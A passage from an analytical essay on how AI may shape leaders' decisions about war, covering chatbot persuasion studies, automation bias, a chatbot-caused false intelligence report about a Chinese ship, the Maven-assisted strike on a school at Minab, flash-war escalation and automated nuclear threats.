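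All this came from a discussion among experts, who did not measure how any public reacts to such a video. It is also unclear how much AI adds, because a misattributed photograph can inflame people too, and a real crisis usually involves real deaths that anger them. AI makes convincing fakes cheaper and faster to produce, which matters most in the first hours, before journalists can reach the scene.

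### Persuasion by chatbots

The evidence on persuasion is much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in these ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

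Randomly chosen members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points. The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

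The advantage seems to come from how much information the AI systems can deliver. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

AI can also persuade people on other topics, and it can change their behaviour as well as their attitudes. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le found that models from four American companies were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more than three times as effective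 as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

Telling people that AI wrote a political message may not make it much less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by almost 10 points on average. Labelling them as written by an AI or a human expert made no difference, even though most people believed the labels.

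The effects could be quite different in a real crisis. Participants in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation, but a voter can simply close the chat. The conversations were also mostly about ordinary policy questions. People might be easier to persuade about an unfamiliar island than about taxes, or much harder to persuade if their own soldiers had just died there.

The larger effect may come from questions people ask on their own initiative. Hundreds of millions already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and many would presumably ask what was happening if war seemed close. If a model gave long answers that favoured one course of action, the exchange would closely resemble the conversations in these experiments. Whether the answers pushed people towards war or away from it would depend on the model and the company behind it.

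A 13-point shift among participants does not imply a 13-point shift in a country. Even a national shift of that size would be much smaller than the difference in the Knesset experiment, where one group read of overwhelming support and the other of overwhelming opposition. Losing 13 points might matter to a leader with 52% support but go unnoticed by one with 80%.

Leaders could use the same tools to make backing down easier. A government that wanted to settle could have chatbots explain the terms to millions of doubtful voters and answer each voter's objections. In the island example, cutting the audience cost from 30 to below 20 would make backing down the better choice again. Experiments on persuasion give no reason to think that AI is better at winning support for wars than for compromises.

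### Blaming the machine

AI could also give leaders a new excuse for backing down. The excuses that Snyder and Borghard list redescribe events so that retreat no longer looks like weakness, and leaders could use an AI malfunction in the same way. A president might call off retaliation for a cyberattack by saying that software had wrongly blamed the other country. A government whose drone had crossed a border might say that its navigation system had failed.

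A government that blames its AI system for an incident also has to convince the other country. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. People also tend to see a rival's actions as more planned and coordinated than they are, and may assume that its AI system did what its designers wanted. Blaming the software may therefore calm a government's own public while making the other country angrier.

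That experiment did not address how voters would treat their own leader. Some scholars think voters punish empty threats as a sign of incompetence, but a president who admits that faulty software nearly caused a war may not look any more competent. Blaming the software is probably most useful to a leader who can hold a predecessor, a contractor or an ally responsible for it.

Calling a machine's action a mistake also conflicts with using the machine to make threats believable, which is the idea behind the survey of British members of Parliament. A leader who has advertised giving up control to a machine can hardly expect foreigners to believe that its next move was a mistake.

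### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 show how hard it is to link false content to a leader's decision. Both countries have nuclear weapons and huge numbers of social media users. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Early on 7 May, India struck nine sites it described as terrorist infrastructure. It called the strikes measured and non-escalatory because they had avoided Pakistani military facilities. The two sides then exchanged drone, missile and artillery fire and attacked each other's air bases before agreeing to a ceasefire on 10 May.

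False material spread widely in both countries. One altered video appeared to show a Pakistani military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two aircraft, and some Indian news outlets presented it as real. But much of the false material was made without AI. People passed off clips from the video game *Arma 3* as combat footage, and Indian television channels falsely reported that India's navy had attacked the port of Karachi.

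The altered video and the Karachi reports appeared after India's first strikes, so they can't have caused India's decision to strike. The anger behind that decision came from a real massacre, and India's government had two weeks to consider its response. The fakes could have contributed to the escalation on 9 and 10 May, but no public evidence shows that either government acted on them or on the reaction to them. They also didn't prevent a ceasefire, which came within two days of the Karachi reports.

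False reports of victory may even have made it easier for both governments to stop fighting. Each told its people that it had won, and a public that believes this has less reason to punish its leaders for ending the conflict. But that public may also want to keep fighting. Some Indian nationalists were furious about the ceasefire and directed so much online abuse at Vikram Misri, the foreign secretary who had announced it, that he restricted access to his X account, but the government did not reverse its decision.

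## The case that machine advice settles the choice before the leader does

Voters, party rivals and generals put pressure on a leader who already has some understanding of the crisis. AI can also help shape that understanding. On this view, presidents will still give the orders, but software that selects the facts and draws up the options will leave them little to decide.

### How a filter can determine the result

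A leader in a crisis seldom sees the raw evidence. By the time it reaches a briefing, analysts, staff officers and advisers have each left something out. The leader can accept or reject what remains, but cannot weigh facts or choose options that nobody mentioned.

In the blockade example, the president would stop the freighter only if the chance that it carried missile parts was above 75%. The software estimated 60%, so the president let the ship pass. If the software had wrongly estimated 90%, the president would have stopped it. The president's authority and values would be the same in both cases, so the software's error alone would explain the different decision.

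A list of options can have the same effect. Suppose the president's first choice is for a neutral country to search the freighter in port, the second is to board it at sea, and the last is to let it go. If the briefing offers only boarding the ship or letting it go, the president will board it. Whoever left out the search in port has made the crisis more dangerous without giving an order.

Filtered advice settles the choice only if the president has no other source of facts and does not ask what is missing. Human staffs have always filtered what leaders see, so the argument about AI also depends on a machine's filtering being harder to notice or question than a person's.

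Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who directs a programme on wargames and crisis simulation at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Schneider says a bad intelligence officer does not tell colleagues how uncertain the data is and may not even ask where it came from. According to Schneider, AI makes it "so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and lets the officer see much less of the sources behind it.

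A commander who doubts an analyst's conclusion can ask to see the photograph or intercepted call behind it. If the conclusion came from a chatbot, the analyst may not know which photograph or call it was based on. The chatbot can produce an explanation, but that explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

In *Before Algorithmic Armageddon* (2024), an article on AI and the decision to go to war, the political theorist Toni Erskine argues that people tend to mistake AI systems for responsible agents. Officials who feel that a machine shares responsibility for a war may be less careful about starting one, even if the machine only gave advice.

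### How readily people accept a machine's advice

The argument depends heavily on automation bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers also varied how hard the task was and whether they described the adviser as highly competent.

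People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overrate themselves. Participants' answers also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

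If soldiers and officials follow the same curve, the riskiest time may come soon after an organisation adopts AI, when many people have used the tools enough to like them but not enough to have seen them fail. The US military may be at about that point. More than 1.3 million of its personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, within five months, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*.

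The experiment is only indirect evidence about crises. Its participants were members of the public with little at stake. Identifying an aircraft also has a right answer, so the researchers could tell when someone had trusted the machine too much. Nobody can score advice on whether to blockade a port that way, so an official who follows bad advice may never learn that it was bad, and would then have no reason to trust the machine less next time.

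Professionals also seem to defer to machine advice. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that military personnel in the early days of the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas targets, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. But this reporting does not show how the same people would have treated a list drawn up by human analysts, and an army in a hurry may approve almost any list.

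### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported on CNN on 18 September that AI had helped to produce a false intelligence report, which circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Their account rests on four anonymous people familiar with the episode.

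The report came from an analyst at US Special Operations Command, who had asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on the ship's cargo list. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

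The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that a chatbot had supplied the identification, and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources described the report as "entirely false", and CNN also quoted the judgment that it "almost started a war".

Much about the incident is still unknown. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* notes that CNN did not say where the ship was bound. Nobody has explained publicly what made officials re-examine the report, what checks it had already passed, or whether the analyst suspected a mistake. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The difference may matter little, since a former senior official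 quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* said internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Laying out a chatbot's answer as an official report makes it look as if colleagues have already checked it, so readers may not see the need to check it themselves.

The format could hide how likely a tool's warning is to be wrong. As a rough illustration, suppose 1,000 ships pass through a region and ten carry nuclear components. A tool that is right nine times out of ten would flag nine of those ten, but also 99 of the 990 harmless ships. Only nine of the 108 flagged ships, about 8%, would be carrying nuclear components. An official who knew that a chatbot had flagged a ship could treat this as a reason to investigate, but one who read only that the ship carried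 nuclear components would have no reason to make the calculation.

People kept the authority throughout. Somebody in the chain of command must have approved the preparations, although the published accounts do not name that person or make clear whether President Trump knew. The chatbot still had great influence, because its false identification was the reason for the operation. The analyst might have misread the manifest without the chatbot, but CNN's account contains no sign that anyone suspected the ship before the chatbot answered.

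People also had the power to stop the operation and used it, but worryingly late. Somebody may have checked because boarding a Chinese ship is an unusually serious step. Research on algorithm aversion suggests that people become more cautious about trusting software as the stakes rise. A false report that led to a less alarming order might not have been caught.

Some of CNN's sources think such reports are fairly common. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that, according to one source, similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies since these tools came into wide use. Officials also said AI had pressured analysts to produce reports faster. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* adds that the US government has no single standard for checking what the tools produce, and that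 several sources thought younger analysts were too ready to trust them. These are the impressions of a few unnamed people, and nobody has published a count of the errors.

### Maven and the school at Minab

A chatbot created the error about the ship, but at Minab, a town in southern Iran, AI passed on an error that people had made years earlier. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the town's Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, which stood on land that had once been part of a military compound.

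Sources differ on the death toll. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian figures are higher and inconsistent. Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026) gives 168 dead. Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* cites Iranian authorities for a total of 175, including 168 schoolgirls. Outlets may have changed what the figure of 168 refers to as they repeated it. All of these sources are consistent with more than 150 dead, most of them children.

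US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System. The software, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture that commanders use to choose targets and direct operations. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that it supported almost all of the roughly 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

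US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds, and O'Connor puts the total after a month at 13,000. In past wars, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how they fitted an operation's aims. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told reporters that Maven had cut much of that work to several minutes.

The same officials describe how the school came to be on the list. A US military database classified the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base, with separate entrances, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

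NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a *New York Times* report that targeting officials relied on seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with commercial images from 2017 and 2018, which show the changes to the site. The Pentagon's report might explain the discrepancy, but the Pentagon has not released it.

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. A single team working around the clock for three days would have had about four minutes per target. Several teams could have divided the work, so they probably had longer for each target, but the time was clearly short.

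The school was still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it went into Maven with the other candidate targets, and Maven recommended striking it on the first day. The process also called for reviews by intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Investigators found that confidence in the military label stayed high at every stage.

The number of reviews was misleading because they were not independent. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing that a label is wrong. If they check separately, using different evidence, all five will miss the mistake only about 3% of the time. If they all rely on the same database entry, they will tend to miss it together, so five reviews will catch few more mistakes than one.

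Some Central Command staff also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it is not clear why. If they skipped checks because the software raised no warning, they made what researchers who study automation bias call an error of omission.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, which were another possible check on mistakes. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. It did not review the school, partly because planners had chosen not to involve it. Such reviews were optional, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

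A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users of such tools often work from assumptions that differ from the contract. Palantir may be right about its legal duties, and staff at Central Command may still have relied on a data check that nobody had promised them.

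Commanders have defended the use of AI in general. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper said that it let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", and he has maintained that humans have the final say over targets. Humans seem to have had the final say at Minab. The New Indian Express points out that no available reporting shows an AI system deciding to attack a school.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released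 them by 26 November. Most of what is public about the targeting process therefore comes from anonymous officials, who may prefer describing a chain of small failures to naming the people responsible.

On their account, American commanders had the authority to strike. The database entry, which people had failed to correct, most influenced the choice of the school. Maven's influence is harder to judge. It recommended the site for the first day, and its speed made it feasible to list 1,000 targets so quickly. Slower planners might have consulted the same database and made the same mistake, but they would have had more time to order a new satellite picture. Even an ordinary commercial image would have shown a playground.

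Many people also had formal authority to stop the strike, but none of them did, apparently because the label gave them no reason to. The reviewers at Minab seem to have relied on the record of the evidence, whereas officials in the ship case eventually examined the evidence directly.

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. Central Command also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of adjustments to Maven and new public data sources on where civilians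 are. It also reports that some defence officials and experts have privately warned that the chance of a similar strike is still high.

These changes give Central Command staff some of the protection they wrongly assumed they already had, and a better reason to rely on it. If the software catches most stale records, reviewers may look less carefully for the ones it misses, as people tend to do with reliable automation.

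### Bad intelligence before AI

Sceptics can reply that nothing in either case is new. The ship has a close precedent. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US forces shadowed it until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. American intelligence made that mistake without using a chatbot. The precedent also suggests that "almost started a war" is too strong, because the two governments agreed on a peaceful way to search the ship. But a boarding in 2026, with armed Americans on a Chinese ship during a war, could have been much harder to contain.

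The most serious precedent, which involved heads of government, dates from October 2002, when US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The public version of their assessment left out many of the caveats, and investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion. People can evidently turn a doubtful finding into a confident document without AI.

Human crews also kill civilians by mistake. In 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes* killed 290 people after misreading data from the ship's combat system. The US Navy's investigation found that the system had correctly recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, but the crew reported a descending Iranian fighter. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. The crew would have done better if it had relied on the system's data.

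People caught the error about the ship, so machine advice does not always settle the decision. The most natural explanation is that the advice carries great weight until somebody questions it, and that whether anyone does depends on how much time they have, what is at stake and whether they can see the original evidence. This is a weaker claim than saying that AI decides, but it fits both cases.

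AI seems to make some of these old problems worse. One of CNN's sources said it "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI which copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. Lewis thinks it matters less whether a person or a machine makes the decision than whether anyone checks the result afterwards.

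Such checks have produced little evidence so far. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. But two notorious cases cannot show how often AI causes or prevents errors. A false alarm that software correctly dismissed would rarely make the news.

### From analysts to heads of government

Neither case shows a machine settling a president's decision. It is unclear whether the false report about the ship even reached the White House. In Iran, Trump's administration chose an overwhelming attack, and that choice created the rush in which staff relied so heavily on Maven. So the leader's decision affected how staff used AI at least as much as AI affected any of the leader's decisions.

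An analyst may handle many reports a day, and a planner in a large air campaign may handle dozens of targets, but a head of government makes only a few decisions about war, usually with several advisers who have reasons to disagree. For example, an intelligence chief who wants to discredit a rival agency's report has good reason to ask where it came from.

This protection is weaker if the advisers all depend on the same source. A president who hears the same conclusion from three agencies will probably take it as strong confirmation, but it is closer to a single opinion if all three got it from one database or similar chatbots. The US government's patchwork of tools and rules helps here, because different tools may make different mistakes. But if most of the tools are copies of a few commercial products, the agencies' conclusions may be much less independent than they look.

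Leaders also have their own goals, and they scrutinize advice less when it suits those goals. Historians still disagree about whether President Bush would have invaded Iraq if the intelligence had been more cautious. If a chatbot's report supported a war the president already wanted, it might change little beyond the public justification. It would have more influence on a president who was undecided, or who had no view about a distant ship until the report arrived.

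Software may also influence leaders by making some options easier. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that systems like Maven generate as many valuable targets as possible but do not address whether striking them will win the war. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Sources told Axios that by July, Cooper had informed the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. The war was still going on in November. A president who can order 1,000 strikes in a day may overestimate what bombing can achieve. That is only a plausible reading of the war, since earlier presidents also overestimated air power.

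An analyst's error may affect a leader's decision most directly by causing events that the leader has to respond to. If US forces had boarded the Chinese ship, Trump and President Xi would have faced a real confrontation, perhaps with casualties, whatever the cargo turned out to be. Both would still have had the authority to settle it. But accepting the boarding might have hurt Xi politically, and admitting that a chatbot had caused it might have hurt Trump. The error could have left both leaders with worse choices even if neither had ever read it.

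How far the evidence applies to a crisis probably depends most on how much time leaders have. In a crisis that lasts weeks, a government can send an aircraft to take another photograph, call the other capital or ask a second agency to start again from the original evidence. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a missile warning can do very little of this, and is in much the same position as the reviewers who approved the strike on Minab.

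## The case that leaders will hand decisions to machines

A government that expects to have only minutes to respond to a missile warning could choose its response in advance and have a machine carry it out. Leaders might also delegate because a threat is more believable when nobody can call it off, or because they come to trust machines' judgment over their own. These reasons apply to different decisions, and to some states much more than others.

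### Attacks that leave no time to respond

In a few situations, armed forces already let machines fire without a person approving each shot. A missile flying just above the sea may hit a warship about a minute after the ship's radar detects it, so many ships carry guns or interceptors with an automatic mode. Officers decide beforehand what counts as a threat, and the system applies their rule. This is predelegation to a machine, but the system usually destroys only the incoming missile.

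Automated air defences sometimes destroy the wrong target. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three aircrew. Horowitz blames false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. Britain and the United States were allies, so the deaths didn't set off a crisis. The same mistake could be much more dangerous if the aircraft belonged to a country that was deciding whether to join the war.

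A bigger fear is that two automated forces will respond to each other. Writers on military AI call this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" in the US stock market on 6 May 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to falling prices, and to each other's trades, faster than people could follow. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) puts the loss at around a trillion dollars within minutes, though the market soon recovered.

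Suppose two fleets face each other, and each has programmed its drones to answer any attack within two seconds by launching 1.5 times as many drones as it detects. A fault sends ten drones towards the other fleet. The tenth reply comes within 20 seconds and involves about 580 drones. An officer who needed a minute to work out what was happening could not intervene in time. If each fleet had instead programmed replies half the size of the attack, the exchange would die out after about four replies. People still decide whether the incident grows, but they do so when they write the rule, perhaps months before the crisis.

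The analogy with automated trading is weaker than it looks. Most automated defences shoot down incoming weapons without striking back, so two of them facing each other would not escalate a conflict. A flash war requires both sides to automate retaliation, because the exchange slows to human speed if a person on either side must approve each reply. Drones and missiles also take minutes or hours to reach most targets, whereas a trade takes a fraction of a second. The danger is therefore greatest in cyberspace and between forces that are very close together.

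In 2010 an exchange's software paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades. A war would be worse in this respect, because two countries at war have no exchange to impose a pause, and the sinking of a ship can't be undone.

In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Denise Garcia warns that people may watch an escalation they started but cannot control. She gives no example, and nobody has yet documented such an escalation between two states. That is only mildly reassuring, because few states have automated retaliation on a scale that could produce one.

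### States that doubt they could retaliate

Lack of time matters most when a state could lose its nuclear forces, or the leaders who control them, in a single attack. Horowitz therefore expects the risks a state takes with AI to depend on its confidence in its second-strike capability. A state that trusts its missile submarines to survive gains little from saving a few minutes, because it can wait for better information. But if a state could lose its forces or leaders in those minutes, it may see automation as its only way to retaliate.

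On this argument, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted than the United States. Russia might be too, because its conventional forces are weaker than America's and it may have to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Horowitz adds that authoritarian rulers often distrust their own soldiers. Such a ruler might welcome a system that leaves fewer people able to refuse a launch order. But Singer expects autocrats not to delegate, partly because they want to keep power for themselves. A ruler could satisfy both aims by keeping the decision to launch and automating the steps that carry it out.

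AI could also make more states feel insecure. Drones could follow the trucks that carry mobile missiles, and sensors in narrow stretches of sea could detect submarines heading for the open ocean. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former Biden administration officials disagree about how soon this might matter. Chris McGuire doubts that any country can count on hiding something as large as a missile submarine even for the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi thinks submarines will not become easy to find soon, but says that even a 10% increase in the risk to them might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

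Horowitz's view is closer to Vaddi's. An attacker has to pass a missile truck's location to a weapon, and the truck may have moved by the time the weapon arrives. Underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly. An attacker would also have to find nearly all of the other side's weapons at once, since a few surviving weapons could still destroy cities. But a government may automate because it fears its forces are vulnerable, whether or not they are.

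The speed of conventional war could have a similar effect. Leaders who expect AI-enabled armies to defeat them within days or hours may fear that they will have no time to decide carefully about nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this could push them towards launch on warning or predelegation. One reason for doubt, he says, is that nuclear war plans already assume that the conventional war is going badly and that time is short. This is less reassuring for states whose nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because an attack on one could look like an attack on the other.

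AI can also give leaders more time, which is the main reply to the argument from speed. Suppose a missile will arrive in ten minutes, staff need four minutes to confirm the warning, and transmitting an order takes two, leaving the leader four minutes to decide. If software cuts confirmation to one minute, the leader has seven. Horowitz suggests that the extra time could let leaders think more slowly and carefully, and reduce the pressure to strike first in response to a false warning.

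Leaders benefit from these minutes only if they trust the software the right amount. Horowitz expects confidence in a new technology to pass through three stages. At first people overrate it, which encourages automation bias. Accidents and disappointments may then make them trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come to match its performance. Officers who trusted the software too much might pass on a false alarm, while those who trusted it too little might ignore its correct finding that an alarm was false.

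Fast detection therefore helps keep the decision with people in a secure state, but the same software could trigger an automatic launch in an insecure one. The argument that faster detection gives leaders more time to think holds for the United States, which has submarines at sea and can wait before responding. It is much weaker for a government that expects its leaders to be killed before they can use the extra minutes.

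### What the United States is automating

Horowitz's argument implies that the United States has little reason to automate nuclear launch, and Vaddi says no American nuclear delivery system can currently act autonomously. But the Pentagon is trying to quickly automate much of its other work. In a January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth ordered the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026).

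The strategy sets up seven projects, each with a single leader and monthly progress reports. Agent Network is meant to develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Swarm Forge brings combat units and technology companies together to find new ways of using AI in combat. Ender's Foundry is meant to improve simulations. Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release.

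Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the extent to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend. He listed testing and certification rules among the possible "blockers" to remove, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law.

This counts against the view that armed forces will delegate slowly because they test their systems strictly. Officers may still want thorough testing, but their civilian superior has told them to treat delay as the greater risk. Horowitz anticipated this conflict between cautious generals and politicians who expect wars at machine speed. However, the strategy covers everything from office software to weapons, and its unclassified text doesn't mention nuclear forces. Although it is good evidence that AI will spread quickly through planning and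 targeting, it does little to show who will control a nuclear launch.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command is meant to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces, because the Pentagon's usual way of buying weapons cannot keep up with the technology, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The war in Ukraine is also part of the reason, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties there.

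The command does not exist yet. Officials plan to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command in initial operation by 1 October, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Vincent says creating the command requires legislation. *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says the president can establish it under existing law but may need Congress to give it the planned budget and purchasing powers. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support in Congress was uncertain.

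The command's approved mission is mostly to build, buy and sustain uncrewed systems, so it is less of a transfer of decisions to machines than its name suggests. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes about $54 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated systems", according to DefenseScoop, a category that includes drones flown by people. But no armed force could find a pilot for each of hundreds of thousands of drones. Schwartz and Horowitz expect states to invest in millions of drones on land, at sea and in the air, and think they will be hard to manage without AI. A government that buys that many drones is likely to automate more of their decisions later, even if it has no plan to do so now.

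Vaddi describes how this could extend to nuclear war. A president might approve an option for destroying an enemy's nuclear forces. Autonomous weapons already in the region would then find and attack the mobile launchers, so machines would choose when and where to carry out most of the president's order. McGuire thinks that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI would probably make many of the later ones.

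In such a war the president would have the authority to start the attack but little power to stop it. If the enemy offered to surrender after an hour, a president who had approved each strike separately could stop approving them, but one who had released a thousand autonomous weapons would need a way to recall them that worked while the enemy was jamming communications.

### Threats that nobody can call off

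A leader who has plenty of time to decide may still hand a decision to a machine to frighten an opponent. Schelling's theory of brinkmanship explains how this could work. An opponent may not believe a plain threat of nuclear war, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But a state can make war more likely whether or not anyone wants it, for example by raising the alert level of its forces. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". The opponent then has to fear an accident or a loss of control as well as a deliberate decision.

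Theorists often compare giving up control in a crisis to a move in the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A computer that launches weapons automatically would commit a leader in the same way. The trick fails disastrously if the other driver doesn't see it or has done the same thing.

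Suppose a nuclear-armed state seizes a province and threatens a nuclear strike if the victim's allies intervene. Giving up the province would be a loss of 10 for the allies, and a nuclear strike would be a loss of 1,000. If p is their estimate of the chance that intervening leads to a strike, their expected loss from intervening is 1,000p, ignoring the other losses from fighting. They should concede if 1,000p is greater than 10, which means p is greater than 1%.

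A threat can therefore succeed even if it is very unlikely to be carried out. If the allies think a human leader has only a 0.5% chance of launching, their expected loss from intervening is 5, and they intervene. If they think a computer has control and put the chance at 5%, the expected loss is 50, and they concede. The more the province is worth to the allies, the higher the chance of a launch must be before they should concede. If it is worth 100 to them, they should concede only if the chance is above 10%.

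The numbers also show why the leader making the threat might avoid automation. Suppose that leader gains 10 if the allies concede and loses 1,000 if nuclear war breaks out, and that defiance carries a 5% chance of war. Defiance then has an expected loss of 50, so the leader must be more than 83% sure that the allies will concede before the threat is worth making. Even if they were certain to concede, a 1% chance that the computer launched by mistake would add an expected loss of 10 and cancel the whole gain. This helps to explain Reiter's finding that leaders rarely tie their own hands.

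Perimeter, the Soviet backup launch system, is the closest real case of an automated nuclear threat, but people still had to switch it on and make the final decision to launch. Horowitz writes that, in most accounts, the system would first alert the General Staff and wait for a response. If none came, it would pass authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Experts disagree about the details and about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

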